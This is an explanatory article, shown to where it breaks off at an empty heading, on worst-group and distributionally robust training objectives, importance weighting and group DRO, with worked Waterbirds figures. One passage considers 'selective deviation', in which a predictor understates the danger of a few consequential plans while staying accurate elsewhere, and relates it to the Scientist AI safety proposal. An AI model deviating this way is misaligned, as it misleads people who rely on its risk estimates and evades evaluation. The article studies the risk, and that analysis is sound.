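# Worst-group and distributionally robust training objectives as limits on concentrated error

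## How a low average error can hide a large one

Worst-group and distributionally robust training objectives are meant to keep a machine-learning model's errors small on every part of its work that matters. Standard training minimizes only the average error, so a model can have an excellent average and still be badly wrong on a small set of cases, such as photographs with an unusual background, speakers of one dialect, or a kind of question that comes up once in 100,000 times. Some alternatives give chosen examples more weight. Others train the model against the least favourable mixture of data from a chosen set of mixtures, which is what "distributionally robust" means, or against the worst few percent of cases, whichever those turn out to be. All of these methods change what the training procedure averages.

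### Loss, noise floor and excess loss

A training procedure needs a number for how wrong the model is on a single example. This number is the loss. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimization, adds up the losses on all n examples in the training set, divides by n, and adjusts the model to make the result smaller:

average loss = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) / n

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on each of three examples and 2.1 on a fourth, while another has a loss of 0.6 on each of the four. Both have an average loss of 0.6, so a procedure that minimizes average loss ranks them equally.

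A predictor here takes a query and returns probabilities for its possible answers. Its usual loss is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer, measured in nats. If that probability was 90%, the loss is 0.105 nats; at 50% it is 0.693, and at 1% it is 4.6. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a confident mistake on a single case produces a large loss.

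Some loss is unavoidable. When the best available evidence puts the chance of rain at 70%, a forecaster who gives 70% loses 0.357 nats if it rains and 1.204 if it stays dry, for an expected loss of 0.611 nats. No forecaster with the same evidence can expect to do better, and this minimum is called the noise floor. An overconfident forecaster who gives 90% expects to lose 0.765 nats. Excess loss is the expected loss minus the noise floor, which here is 0.154 nats. It is the part that better forecasting could remove, and it is never negative.

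An excess loss of 5 nats is a gross error. It corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of 0.7% when that answer is certain, or giving one side of a fair coin toss about one chance in 88,000. Log loss penalizes underestimating an outcome less when the outcome is itself unlikely. A predictor that puts a real 1% risk at one in a million has an excess loss of only 0.08 nats, even though it understates the risk by a factor of 10,000.

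### What a small set adds to the average

Let a set of cases make up a share p of the total, with a mean excess loss of E, and let R be the mean excess loss on all the other cases. Then

average excess loss = pE + (1 − p)R

The set adds pE to the average. Since R cannot be negative, pE is at most the average, so E is at most the average divided by p.

Consider a predictor with an average excess loss of 0.001 nats. If the error were spread evenly over questions with certain answers, the predictor would be giving the right answer 99.9% every time. Now let one case in 100,000 have an excess of 5 nats. Those cases add 0.00001 × 5 = 0.00005 nats, which is 5% of the total. Twenty separate sets of this kind would fit within the same average. The limits for sets of other sizes follow from the same division:

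| Share of cases in the set | Largest possible mean excess loss | Probability given to a certain outcome at that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 nats | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 nat | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 nats | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 nats | practically zero |

At one case in 100 the average still forces reasonable answers. At one in 10,000 it permits almost anything.

Measuring the average loss on a finite test can hide the error further. A random test of 100,000 new cases will contain, on average, one case from a set with a share of one in 100,000, and has a 37% chance of containing none. The average loss also varies by chance. If every case were as uncertain as the rain forecast, the standard error of the average would be about 0.0012 nats, some 25 times the 0.00005 nats that the bad set adds. The noise floor is usually unknown too, so an evaluator who measures a total loss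 of 0.612 nats cannot tell whether the avoidable part is 0.001 or 0.05 nats.

### The Waterbirds task

The same arithmetic appears in trained networks. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, an image task that became a standard test in this field. Its images show birds cut from one collection of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. The model has to label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or as a landbird. Two bird types and two backgrounds, water and land, make four groups. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, so the background usually matches the bird type but sometimes misleads. Researchers call this a spurious correlation.

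Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained a network on this task by minimizing average loss. It reached 97.3% average accuracy, but only 72.6% on waterbirds over land. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier trained a standard network with the same 97.3% average and an accuracy of 60.0% on its worst group. A talk on that work by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues gives its error in all four groups, and *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of training images in each. With these figures the pE identity can be worked for both networks, using error rates in place of excess loss:

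| Group | Training images | Share | Error, Liu and colleagues | Points added to average error | Error, Sagawa and colleagues | Points added to average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.7% | 0.51 | 0.4% | 0.29 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 26.7% | 1.02 | 21% | 0.81 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 27.4% | 0.32 | 40% | 0.47 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 3.7% | 0.82 | 5% | 1.10 |
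| All | 4,795 | 100% | | 2.67 | | 2.67 |

The two networks' average accuracies agree to the second decimal place, but one mislabels 27% of waterbirds over land and the other 40%. In Liu and colleagues' network, the two groups with mismatched backgrounds make up 5% of the images but account for half of the errors. If that network had mislabelled every waterbird over land, its average accuracy would still have been 96.5%.

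The average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. The test images split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training images. Liu and colleagues' figures are consistent with the same weighting. Their average of 97.3% would fall to 85.4% if the four groups counted equally.

These older results came from image classifiers of a 2016 design, and methods that train for the worst group soon narrowed the gap considerably. But other researchers also found a large gap under standard training. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 98.1% accuracy on average and 70.7% on the worst group for its own standard network. The gap also appears in tasks that don't involve birds. When networks were trained to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, Liu and colleagues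 found 95.6% average accuracy but 47.2% on blond men, who make up under 1% of the training images. For detecting toxic online comments, they found 92.6% on average and 57.4% on toxic comments that mention Christians.

A group's accuracy is also an average, so it can hide large errors on subgroups within it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most methods dropped noticeably. The paper also includes tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so part of the error in the original figures may come from wrong labels rather than the networks.

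### Two causes with the same trace

Concentrated error is a large excess loss on a small share of cases, hidden by a low average. In Waterbirds it fairly clearly comes from the link between bird and background. A rule that used only the background would label 95% of the training images correctly but get both mismatched groups entirely wrong. Using the background therefore lowers the average loss a lot, and giving it up would lower the loss little further. Scarce data also contributes. The standard network of Sagawa and colleagues labelled all of its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but failed on new images of the same kind. A large network can fit so few images one by one without learning what a waterbird looks like on land.

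A second possible cause is selective deviation, in which a predictor departs from its best estimate on a few consequential queries but stays accurate elsewhere. For example, a predictor might assess the risks of nearly all industrial plans accurately, but report a low risk for the few that could do serious harm, even though its other answers imply a high one. If those queries make up one case in 100,000, with an excess loss of 5 nats each, they add 0.00005 nats to the average. An error of the same size in the predictor's best estimates would add the same amount, because the identity includes only the share of cases and their mean loss, not the cause of the loss.

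Distinguishing accidental errors from selective deviation requires evidence beyond the average error. Accidental errors are concentrated where examples are few or where a misleading clue fails, and more examples of the right kind should reduce them. Errors from selective deviation would depend on the consequences of the answer, even in subjects with plentiful data, and would tend to lean in the same direction, such as toward understating danger. The two patterns could overlap, because queries with very serious consequences are often rare. The Waterbirds results show how much error an average can conceal, but they are evidence only of accidental errors.

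The distinction matters for Scientist AI, a proposal to base safer AI on a predictor that has no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a set of initial assumptions and a fixed body of data. They require a training objective that equals zero for the posterior and is positive for every other predictor. A loss of exactly zero would therefore rule out selective deviation on every query the objective covers. Real training uses finite computation, so the loss stays above zero. A small average loss limits the sum of the pE terms but does not determine which queries the error falls on. Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor may be overconfident on rare queries after finite training, and that localized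 deviations remain possible among predictors with similar losses. Where these errors fall would matter a great deal, because the design also uses the predictor's own estimates of harm to decide which answers to release. Besides a low loss, their safety argument requires that harmful patterns of deviation are rare among predictors at any given loss and that training does not favour them much.

Minimizing average loss protects every set of cases, but the protection weakens as the set shrinks. If the average excess loss is ε, a set containing a fraction p of the cases can have a mean excess loss of up to ε/p. That limit is 10ε for a tenth of all cases, but 100,000ε for one case in 100,000, which hardly constrains the error. Anyone who proposes a different objective therefore has to specify which sets of cases it protects and how strongly.

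## Importance weighting: what extra weight buys and when it does nothing

The ε/p limit is loose for a rare set because the set makes up so little of the average. The simplest remedy is to make it a larger part. An importance weight is a factor w that multiplies an example's loss before the training procedure averages the losses:

weighted average loss = (w₁loss₁ + w₂loss₂ + … + wₙlossₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

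In statistics, the weight for a kind of case is its frequency in the target, meaning the mixture of cases on which the model should do well, divided by its frequency in the training data. Suppose one training query in 100,000 asks whether a dam will fail, but such queries make up a tenth of the target. Each of them gets a weight of 0.1/0.00001 = 10,000, and every other query gets a weight of about 0.9. The weighted average over the training data then has the same expected value as a plain average over the target.

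*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes this ratio as a widely adopted correction for covariate shift, in which the frequency of queries changes but the probabilities of each query's possible answers stay the same. The target can be a forecast of how people will use the model, or a developer can choose it to reflect which errors matter most.

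### Weighting and oversampling

Oversampling has the same aim, but it draws rare examples more often instead of multiplying their losses. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Upsample or Upweight?* for training on languages with very unequal amounts of text. They proved that the methods are equivalent if every step uses the gradient of the whole data set, where the gradient is the direction in which the loss changes fastest as the parameters change. But practical training is stochastic, meaning it estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Oversampling then gives less noisy estimates. The model learns faster but is more likely to overfit, meaning it fits the repeated examples without learning what carries over to new ones. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) also attributes the greater stability of oversampling to its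 less noisy updates.

Weighting and oversampling differ greatly when the rare set is very small. If 10 of 1,000,000 training examples belong to the rare set and must carry half of the total weight, each needs a weight of 99,999 when the others have a weight of 1. With batches of 100, only about one batch in 1,000 contains any of the 10, and the gradient of that batch is roughly 1,000 times its normal size. With oversampling, half of every batch comes from the 10 examples, so each appears five times per step on average.

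Leaving an example out is the same as giving it a weight of 0. Data selection is therefore a special case of weighting, as the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) points out.

### What a share of the weight guarantees

Let a set of cases carry a share τ of the total weight, spread evenly over its members. With E as its mean excess loss and R as the weighted mean excess loss on everything else, the earlier identity becomes

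weighted excess loss = τE + (1 − τ)R

Since R cannot be negative, a weighted excess loss of at most ε means that

E ≤ ε/τ

The share of the weight has replaced the share of the cases, so the limit no longer depends on how rare the set is.

The predictor discussed earlier has an average excess loss of 0.001 nats, 5% of which comes from an excess of 5 nats on one case in 100,000. If those cases are given a tenth of the total weight, they contribute 0.5 nats to a weighted total of about 0.501, which is nearly all of it. A training procedure that brings the weighted total back down to 0.001 must have reduced the mean excess loss on those cases to 0.01 nats or less, and 0.01 nats is the loss from giving a probability of 99% to an outcome that is certain. The bound on the mean excess loss of the other cases loosens only slightly, from ε to ε/0.9, an increase of 11%.

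The bound limits the error of a predictor with a low weighted loss, but it doesn't show that training will find one. The loss here is the expected loss on new cases, which may be high even when the loss on the training examples is low. E is also an average, so a tenth of the set can have ten times the permitted error. The shares have to add up to 1, so if a developer protects 50 separate sets equally, each can have at most 2% of the weight, and the limit for each is 50ε.

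### The statistical price

Extra weight makes the training objective depend more heavily on fewer examples, which makes it noisier. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

*On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) traces the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. The formula gives the number of equally weighted examples, m, whose average loss would have the same variance as the weighted average. If the losses are independent and each has variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)² and a plain average of m losses has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives m = (Σw)²/Σw².

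For the million examples above, Σw is 999,990 + 10 × 99,999 = 1,999,980, and Σw² is very nearly 10¹¹. The effective sample size is about 40. The reason is that half of the objective is now an average over 10 examples. The variance of that average is σ²/10, and taking half of it multiplies the variance by a quarter, which gives σ²/40. The other 999,990 examples add almost no noise. Smaller shares cost much less:

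| Weight on each of the 10 examples | Their share of the weight | Limit on their mean excess loss if ε = 0.001 nats | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 100 nats | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1 nat | about 911,000 |
| 1,010 | 1% | 0.1 nats | about 91,000 |
| 11,111 | 10% | 0.01 nats | about 1,000 |
| 99,999 | 50% | 0.002 nats | about 40 |

A hundredfold weight tightens the limit by a factor of 100 and reduces the effective sample size by 9%. Raising the heavy examples' share of the total weight from a tenth to half tightens the limit by a factor of five but shrinks the effective sample size by a factor of 25. *MDRefine* (2024), a paper on software for molecular simulations, describes the extreme case, in which the heavy examples hold nearly all the weight and the effective sample size equals their number, here 10.

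*balance* (2023), a paper on software for survey data, explains that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the quantity being averaged. If losses vary more in the rare set than elsewhere, the effective sample size is below 40. This number describes how reliably the objective measures what the developer wants to minimize, not how many examples the network learns from. A network asked about dams can use what it learned about concrete and rainfall from the other 999,990 examples. On the rare set itself, the measurement always rests on 10 examples, whatever their weight.

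### Weights that depend on the query

A weight that depends only on the query does not change which answer is best. In the earlier forecasting example, the best available evidence puts the chance of rain at 70%. A weight of 1,000 on that query raises the expected loss of a 70% forecast from 0.611 to 611 and that of a 90% forecast from 0.765 to 765, so the 70% forecast is still best. Because this holds for each query separately, a predictor that can give any answer to any query does best by giving the true probabilities everywhere, whatever the positive weights. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, derives this from the fact that the excess log loss on a query is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a nonnegative measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

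Weights start to matter when the predictor cannot reach that optimum. Suppose 99% of queries concern ordinary plans with a 1% risk of an accident, and 1% concern dangerous plans with a 20% risk. A predictor too simple to tell them apart has to give the same probability for both. It minimizes average log loss by predicting 1.19%, which is nearly right for ordinary plans but leaves an excess loss of 0.395 nats on dangerous ones. If dangerous plans carry half the weight, the prediction rises to 10.5%. This reduces their excess loss to 0.039 nats but increases that of ordinary plans from 0.0002 to 0.076. A predictor that could distinguish the two would give 1% and 20% under either weighting.

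Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out this distinction for statistical models. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities. Shimodaira showed that for such a model, ordinary maximum likelihood, which minimizes unweighted log loss, is the most accurate weighting as the amount of data grows. Other weights would only add noise, because they reduce the effective sample size.

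Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) strengthened the result in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They proved that in the well-specified case no method can beat unweighted training by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if some queries are far more common in the target than in the training data. They also constructed misspecified cases in which unweighted training reaches the wrong solution for the target however much data it has, while weighted training finds the best solution the model allows. Their guarantee for weighted training requires a cap on the largest weight.

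Researchers disagree about which case describes a large neural network. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, which would make weights unnecessary. But their theorem also requires that the loss have a single minimum, that training reach it, and that the sample be large compared with the number of parameters. In their linear regression example with a large shift, the required sample grows as the cube of the number of inputs. A network with billions of parameters and a limited training budget does not fit these conditions well. They also cite earlier work proving that unweighted training is not the best choice for kernel regression, a more flexible kind of model. If a network could represent the right answers but has not finished learning them, weights can still influence which answers it learns.

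### Weights that depend on the outcome

Weights that depend on the outcome do change the best answer. Let the true risk of harm on a query be r, and let the training procedure count every harmful outcome k times. The weighted log loss then has its minimum at

reported risk = kr / (kr + 1 − r)

With a true risk of 5% and k = 10, the reported risk is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%. The weight multiplies the odds of harm by 10, here from 1:19 to 10:19. A true risk of 1% becomes 9%, and a true risk of 50% becomes 91%. Even an ideal predictor makes this error in full, so more data or a larger network doesn't remove it.

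This kind of weighting is common where one outcome is rare. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) treats the low probabilities that an unweighted model gives to the rarer outcome as a bias and uses weights to raise them. That can help someone who needs a yes-or-no classification and wants to avoid missing the rare class, but it makes the output wrong as a probability.

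Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, describe the conflict and a method for recovering the true likelihoods afterwards, which they tested on pneumonia detection. In the ideal case, dividing the odds by k recovers them, but this may work less well in practice. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) recounts earlier work on clinical risk models in which corrections for class imbalance led to systematic overestimates of risk that standard recalibration did not fully remove.

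Developers can easily introduce weights of this kind by accident. A developer who wants more training on dangerous situations might collect them from accident reports. Every query gathered this way has a bad outcome, and similar situations in which nothing went wrong are missing, so the weight depends on the outcome even though it seems to depend on the topic.

Weights based on each example's loss have the same defect. *DataFlex* (2026), in its overview of reweighting for language models, describes a method that gives more weight to examples with higher loss. Suppose a predictor correctly gives an accident a probability of 5%. Its loss is 3.0 nats if the accident happens and 0.05 if it doesn't, so a weight proportional to the loss would count accidents 58 times as heavily and push a correct estimate upward. Basing the weights on a domain's average loss largely avoids this, because no single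 outcome has much influence on the average.

### Why weights fade in networks that fit their data

All of this concerns expected losses, but training uses a finite set of examples. A large network can often fit all of them, and then even a correctly chosen weight may have no effect.

A network with zero loss on every training example minimizes the weighted loss whatever the weights are, because zero times any weight is zero. A network with more parameters than examples can usually fit the training data perfectly in many ways, which give different predictions on new examples. The weighted loss is zero for all of them, so the one that training reaches depends on the path gradient descent takes from its starting point.

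Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, showed that for a linear model with squared loss and linearly independent training inputs, every weighting that brings the training loss to zero produces the same model. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights alter the proportions in the sum, but the parameters can move only within the space that the inputs span, and this space contains exactly one perfect fit.

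Log loss needs a different argument because it never quite reaches zero. A classifier computes a score for each example, and the margin m is the score in favour of the correct label. The data are separable for a model if some setting of its parameters makes every margin positive. Once that has happened, scaling up the parameters increases all the margins and lowers the loss further, so gradient descent keeps doing it. At a large margin the loss is close to e⁻ᵐ. With a weight w it becomes

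w · e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln w)

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln 256, about 5.5, from the margin. That is nearly all of a margin of 6, but less than 1% of a margin of 600. As the margins grow, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the loss almost regardless of their weights. For linear models, gradient descent then approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that keeps the nearest training examples as far away as possible.

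The weights don't affect this boundary because it depends only on the examples' positions. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that giving an example a whole-number weight is the same as repeating it that many times. The copies lie exactly where the original does, so they cannot move the boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of this.

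### Weights from 256:1 to 1:256

The theory was partly a response to an experiment. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, using 5,000 training images of each animal. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. They trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and repeated each run from nine random starting points.

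Byrd and Lipton found that the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs early in training, but they found no clear relation after 1,000 epochs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave the same label to a test image, compared with 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses a majority vote over the nine runs for each weighting. Still, varying the relative weights over a 65,536-fold range apparently changed the final classifier no more than varying the random starting point did.

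We should expect weights to have little effect when the classes barely overlap. A photograph of a cat almost certainly shows a cat, and if r is 0 or 1, even outcome-dependent weights don't change the true answer. Byrd and Lipton therefore also flipped 5% of the training labels at random, which made the classes overlap. The network could still fit every training label, and the weights again had little effect.

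They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning, and the effect of the weights faded there too. But the versions with more extreme weights needed over 100 epochs before their predictions settled, whereas developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four. The experiment shows the eventual result of weighted training. In a run of ordinary length, the weights may still have a lot of influence when training stops.

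Zhai and colleagues extended the theory to weights that change during training, as long as they converge to positive values. This covers group DRO, which keeps moving weight to the group with the highest loss. For squared loss, they proved that a network's predictions under any such scheme come arbitrarily close to those of standard training as the network gets wider. Their demonstration used only six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. Standard training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

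The proofs assume that training continues indefinitely and that the model is either linear or an extremely wide network, whose behaviour stays close to a linear model's. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are strong. The linear approximation leaves out how real networks change their internal features during training, so the theorems explain Byrd and Lipton's experiments but do not prove that every large network must behave this way.

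### Ways to keep the weights in force

Each remedy interferes with a step of the argument. Early stopping ends training before the margins have grown large. L2 regularization penalizes large parameters, so the network can no longer lower its loss by scaling them up. Byrd and Lipton found that this penalty restored part of the importance weights' effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalize large parameters, did not. They were not happy with L2 regularization as a remedy, because the effect of an importance weight then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and nobody had a rule for choosing the two together.

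The penalty also has to be strong enough to keep the training loss from getting close to zero. Zhai and colleagues proved for wide networks with squared loss that if the regularized network's training loss still falls below some small value, its predictions differ from those of standard training by at most an amount proportional to the square root of that value. In the six-image test, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 10, the solutions differed, but the training loss no longer went to zero. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that group DRO needed strong regularization to help.

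Subsampling discards examples from the common class instead of giving them less weight. This moves the maximum-margin boundary by removing some of the points that determine it. When Byrd and Lipton subsampled one of the two classes, the predictions shifted towards the other, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back. The drawback is lost data. If 10 of a million examples are rare, a balanced set contains only 20.

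A fourth approach changes the loss function. Wang and colleagues blamed the exponential tail of log loss and replaced it, for margins above a threshold, with a loss that falls as 1/mᵅ. For such a loss,

w / mᵅ = 1 / (m / w^(1/α))ᵅ

so a weight divides the margin instead of subtracting from it. With α = 1, a weight of 256 makes a margin count as 1/256 of its size, whether that size is 6 or 600. The influence of the weight does not fade as the margins grow, and Wang and colleagues proved that the final boundary of a linear classifier depends on the weights.

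Their analysis also found that, in a model problem with two clusters of data, the error went to zero when the weight on the rare class was close to the cube of the imbalance ratio. With 10 common examples for each rare one, that weight would be about 1,000, rather than the 10 that would match the ratio. The maximum-margin classifier, by contrast, had an error rate of at least one in eight under severe imbalance.

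Wang and colleagues then kept training networks after they fit the training data perfectly, using two image tasks. The first was cats against dogs, with ten times as many cats, and the second was a small version of the hair-colour task, whose rarest group had 33 images. They raised the weights to the power of 1.5 in the first task and 2 in the second, the largest exponents that still allowed stable training. With weights, test accuracy was as much as 9% higher with the new loss than with log loss. However, early stopping helped with both losses, and it left little difference between them on the hair-colour task. The tests measured only accuracy. A developer using the new loss would need a different formula to turn the predictor's scores into probabilities, and would have to check that those probabilities were well calibrated.

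Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the ground between unlimited data and a perfect fit. A common and cheap technique is to keep a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer on a small, separate set of examples. That layer has fewer parameters than there are examples, so it usually can't fit them all, and weights still work. But they have to be larger than the class frequencies suggest. Let π be the share of the rare class and δ the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. For squared loss and normally distributed features, the weight that equalizes the two classes' errors is

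(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio of class frequencies, and the second corrects for limited data. If the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and there are five examples per parameter, the usual ratio is 4 but the required weight is 7. The correction grows without limit as δ approaches 2π, and beyond that point no finite weight equalizes the errors. Multiplying both sides of δ < 2π by the number of examples shows that the number of rare examples must exceed half the number of parameters. For example, ten rare examples could balance a classifier with fewer than 20 parameters.

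Retrained image classifiers needed larger weights when they had fewer examples, as predicted. Stromberg and colleagues had to replace the number of parameters with an estimate of how many features were in use, which was only two or three in their tasks. In their calculations, weighting also beat subsampling, especially with little data. Byrd and Lipton found the opposite, and the result depends on whether the model can fit all of its training examples.

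### Models that see most of their data once

Byrd and Lipton's network went through the same 10,000 photographs 1,000 times. Developers train large language models on far more text and usually show the model most of it only once or a few times. Two steps of the argument that the weights' effect fades then no longer hold. First, the model has not already fitted each new batch, so the weighted loss on that batch estimates the weighted expected loss. Second, even the best predictor cannot be sure of the next word, so the loss stays well above zero and the margins cannot all grow without limit.

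In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of general knowledge and mathematics. Each run used 30 billion tokens, or word fragments, an eighth of them from mathematics. The runs in the weighting comparison used the same data in the same order and differed only in the weight on the mathematics loss. Doubling this weight raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Larger weights raised the mathematics score further but eventually lowered the knowledge score.

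The effect did not fade with longer training. Li and colleagues also developed a rule that weights each domain in inverse proportion to the square root of its current loss. In models trained on knowledge, mathematics and computer code, this rule raised the GSM8K score by 14.8 percentage points after 120 billion tokens and by 17.1 points after 240 billion. If the weights lost their influence as training proceeded, the gain should have shrunk.

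Their theoretical example helps reconcile this with Shimodaira's result. In a linear regression with two domains, one setting of the parameters fits both perfectly, so weights cannot change the optimum. They change how quickly training approaches it in each domain, as if each had its own learning rate. With suitable weights, after a limited number of steps, no change in the data mixture can lower the loss in both domains. Language models are probably in a similar position, able to improve in every domain but stopped long before the optimum.

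These results come from single runs. The domain with extra weight made up an eighth of the data, far more than one query in 100,000, and the required weight was only about 2. Li and colleagues measured test scores, not excess loss on rare cases, and they caution against reading the gains as evidence of improved safety.

Importance weights can lose their effect on a very rare set, even if the model sees nearly everything else only once. *XDoGE* (2025), on training models for less common languages, notes that giving a language a larger share of training than its amount of text supports means sampling that text several times. If a set of 10 examples makes up half of a run of 1,000,000 draws, the network sees each example 50,000 times and can memorize it, after which more draws teach it almost nothing. Weighting the loss in a single pass avoids the repetition, but the network then has to learn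 the set from 10 very large steps. Language model training commonly caps the size of a step, which would cancel most of the weight.

More distinct examples would solve both problems. A developer would need 25,000 of them to fill a tenth of those 1,000,000 draws without using any example more than four times.

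## Group DRO: minimizing the loss of the worst group

Group DRO adjusts how much each group of cases counts during training. The developer defines the groups, and the procedure shifts weight towards whichever group currently has the highest loss. With fixed weights, the developer has to decide before training how much each group should count, but the right amount depends on how hard the group turns out to be.

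### The objective

Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ. A mixture of m groups is a list of shares q₁, …, q_m, none of them negative, that add up to 1. Group DRO looks for the parameters with the lowest loss under the least favourable mixture:

min over θ of [ max over q of ( q₁L₁(θ) + … + q_mL_m(θ) ) ]

For any given model, the least favourable mixture consists entirely of its worst group. The sum in round brackets is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. With group losses of 0.2 and 1.0, an even mixture has a loss of 0.6 and a 10:90 mixture has a loss of 0.92, but the second group alone has a loss of 1.0. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, put this geometrically. The sum is linear in the shares, so its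 maximum lies at a corner of the set of possible mixtures, and each corner is a single group. The objective therefore simplifies to the worst-group loss:

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

Minimizing the worst-group loss is equivalent to finding the smallest t for which some model has L_g(θ) ≤ t on every group. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (2026) uses this form to compute the exact optimum for linear regression with a standard solver, but neural networks need an iterative method.

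### The online algorithm

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight q_g for each group and starts with equal weights. Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a group g uniformly at random and draw one example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size for the weights.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the example's loss, by an amount proportional to q_g.

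Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 1. Multiplying the weights by e^0.2 = 1.221 and e^1 = 2.718 gives 0.611 and 1.359. Dividing by their sum, 1.970, gives new weights of 0.31 and 0.69. This calculation updates both groups together, as in the version Cairney-Leeming and colleagues give. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm changes one group's weight per step, but taking one step on each group gives the same result if the losses don't change between steps.

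If the losses never changed, five such updates would give the second group 98% of the weight. In practice the larger parameter steps on that group reduce its loss, and the weights shift again. The weights depend only on the difference between the losses, because adding the same amount to both losses multiplies both weights by the same factor.

An earlier algorithm selected the group with the worst average loss at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their gradual updates avoid sudden switches between groups, and their training time differs from that of standard training by less than 5%. The procedure needs a group label for every training example, although the finished model does not use one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) counts the need for group labels on all training and validation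 examples as a disadvantage compared with some other methods.

### What a low worst-group loss guarantees

If the expected loss on every named group is at most t, the expected loss on any mixture of those groups is also at most t. Suppose the groups are queries about dams, chemical plants and ordinary buildings, and the predictor has an excess loss of at most 0.01 nats on each. Its average excess loss is then at most 0.01 nats whether dams make up one query in 100,000 or half of all queries, so the developer doesn't need to forecast how often people will ask about each group.

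The worst-group bound also does not weaken as the number of groups grows. With 50 equally weighted groups, a weighted excess loss of ε limits each group's excess loss to 50ε, while a worst-group excess loss of ε limits it to ε. But a worst-group excess loss of ε is harder to reach.

Within a group, the limit for a subset that makes up a share s of the group is t/s, so it is looser for smaller subsets, just as it is under average loss. In the example above, if 1% of the dam queries involve earthquakes, their mean excess loss could be 1 nat. The developer can make earthquake queries a separate group, but only if someone has thought of them. Tail-risk objectives and guarantees over many overlapping groups deal with this problem in different ways.

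As with fixed weights, the guarantee concerns the loss on new cases, which usually differs most from the training loss in small groups. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' regularized Waterbirds networks, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. They therefore added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training has to lower the smaller group's loss further. That value worked best on validation images. Raising C to 4 improved results for the smaller groups but worsened them for the larger ones.

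### When training reaches the optimum

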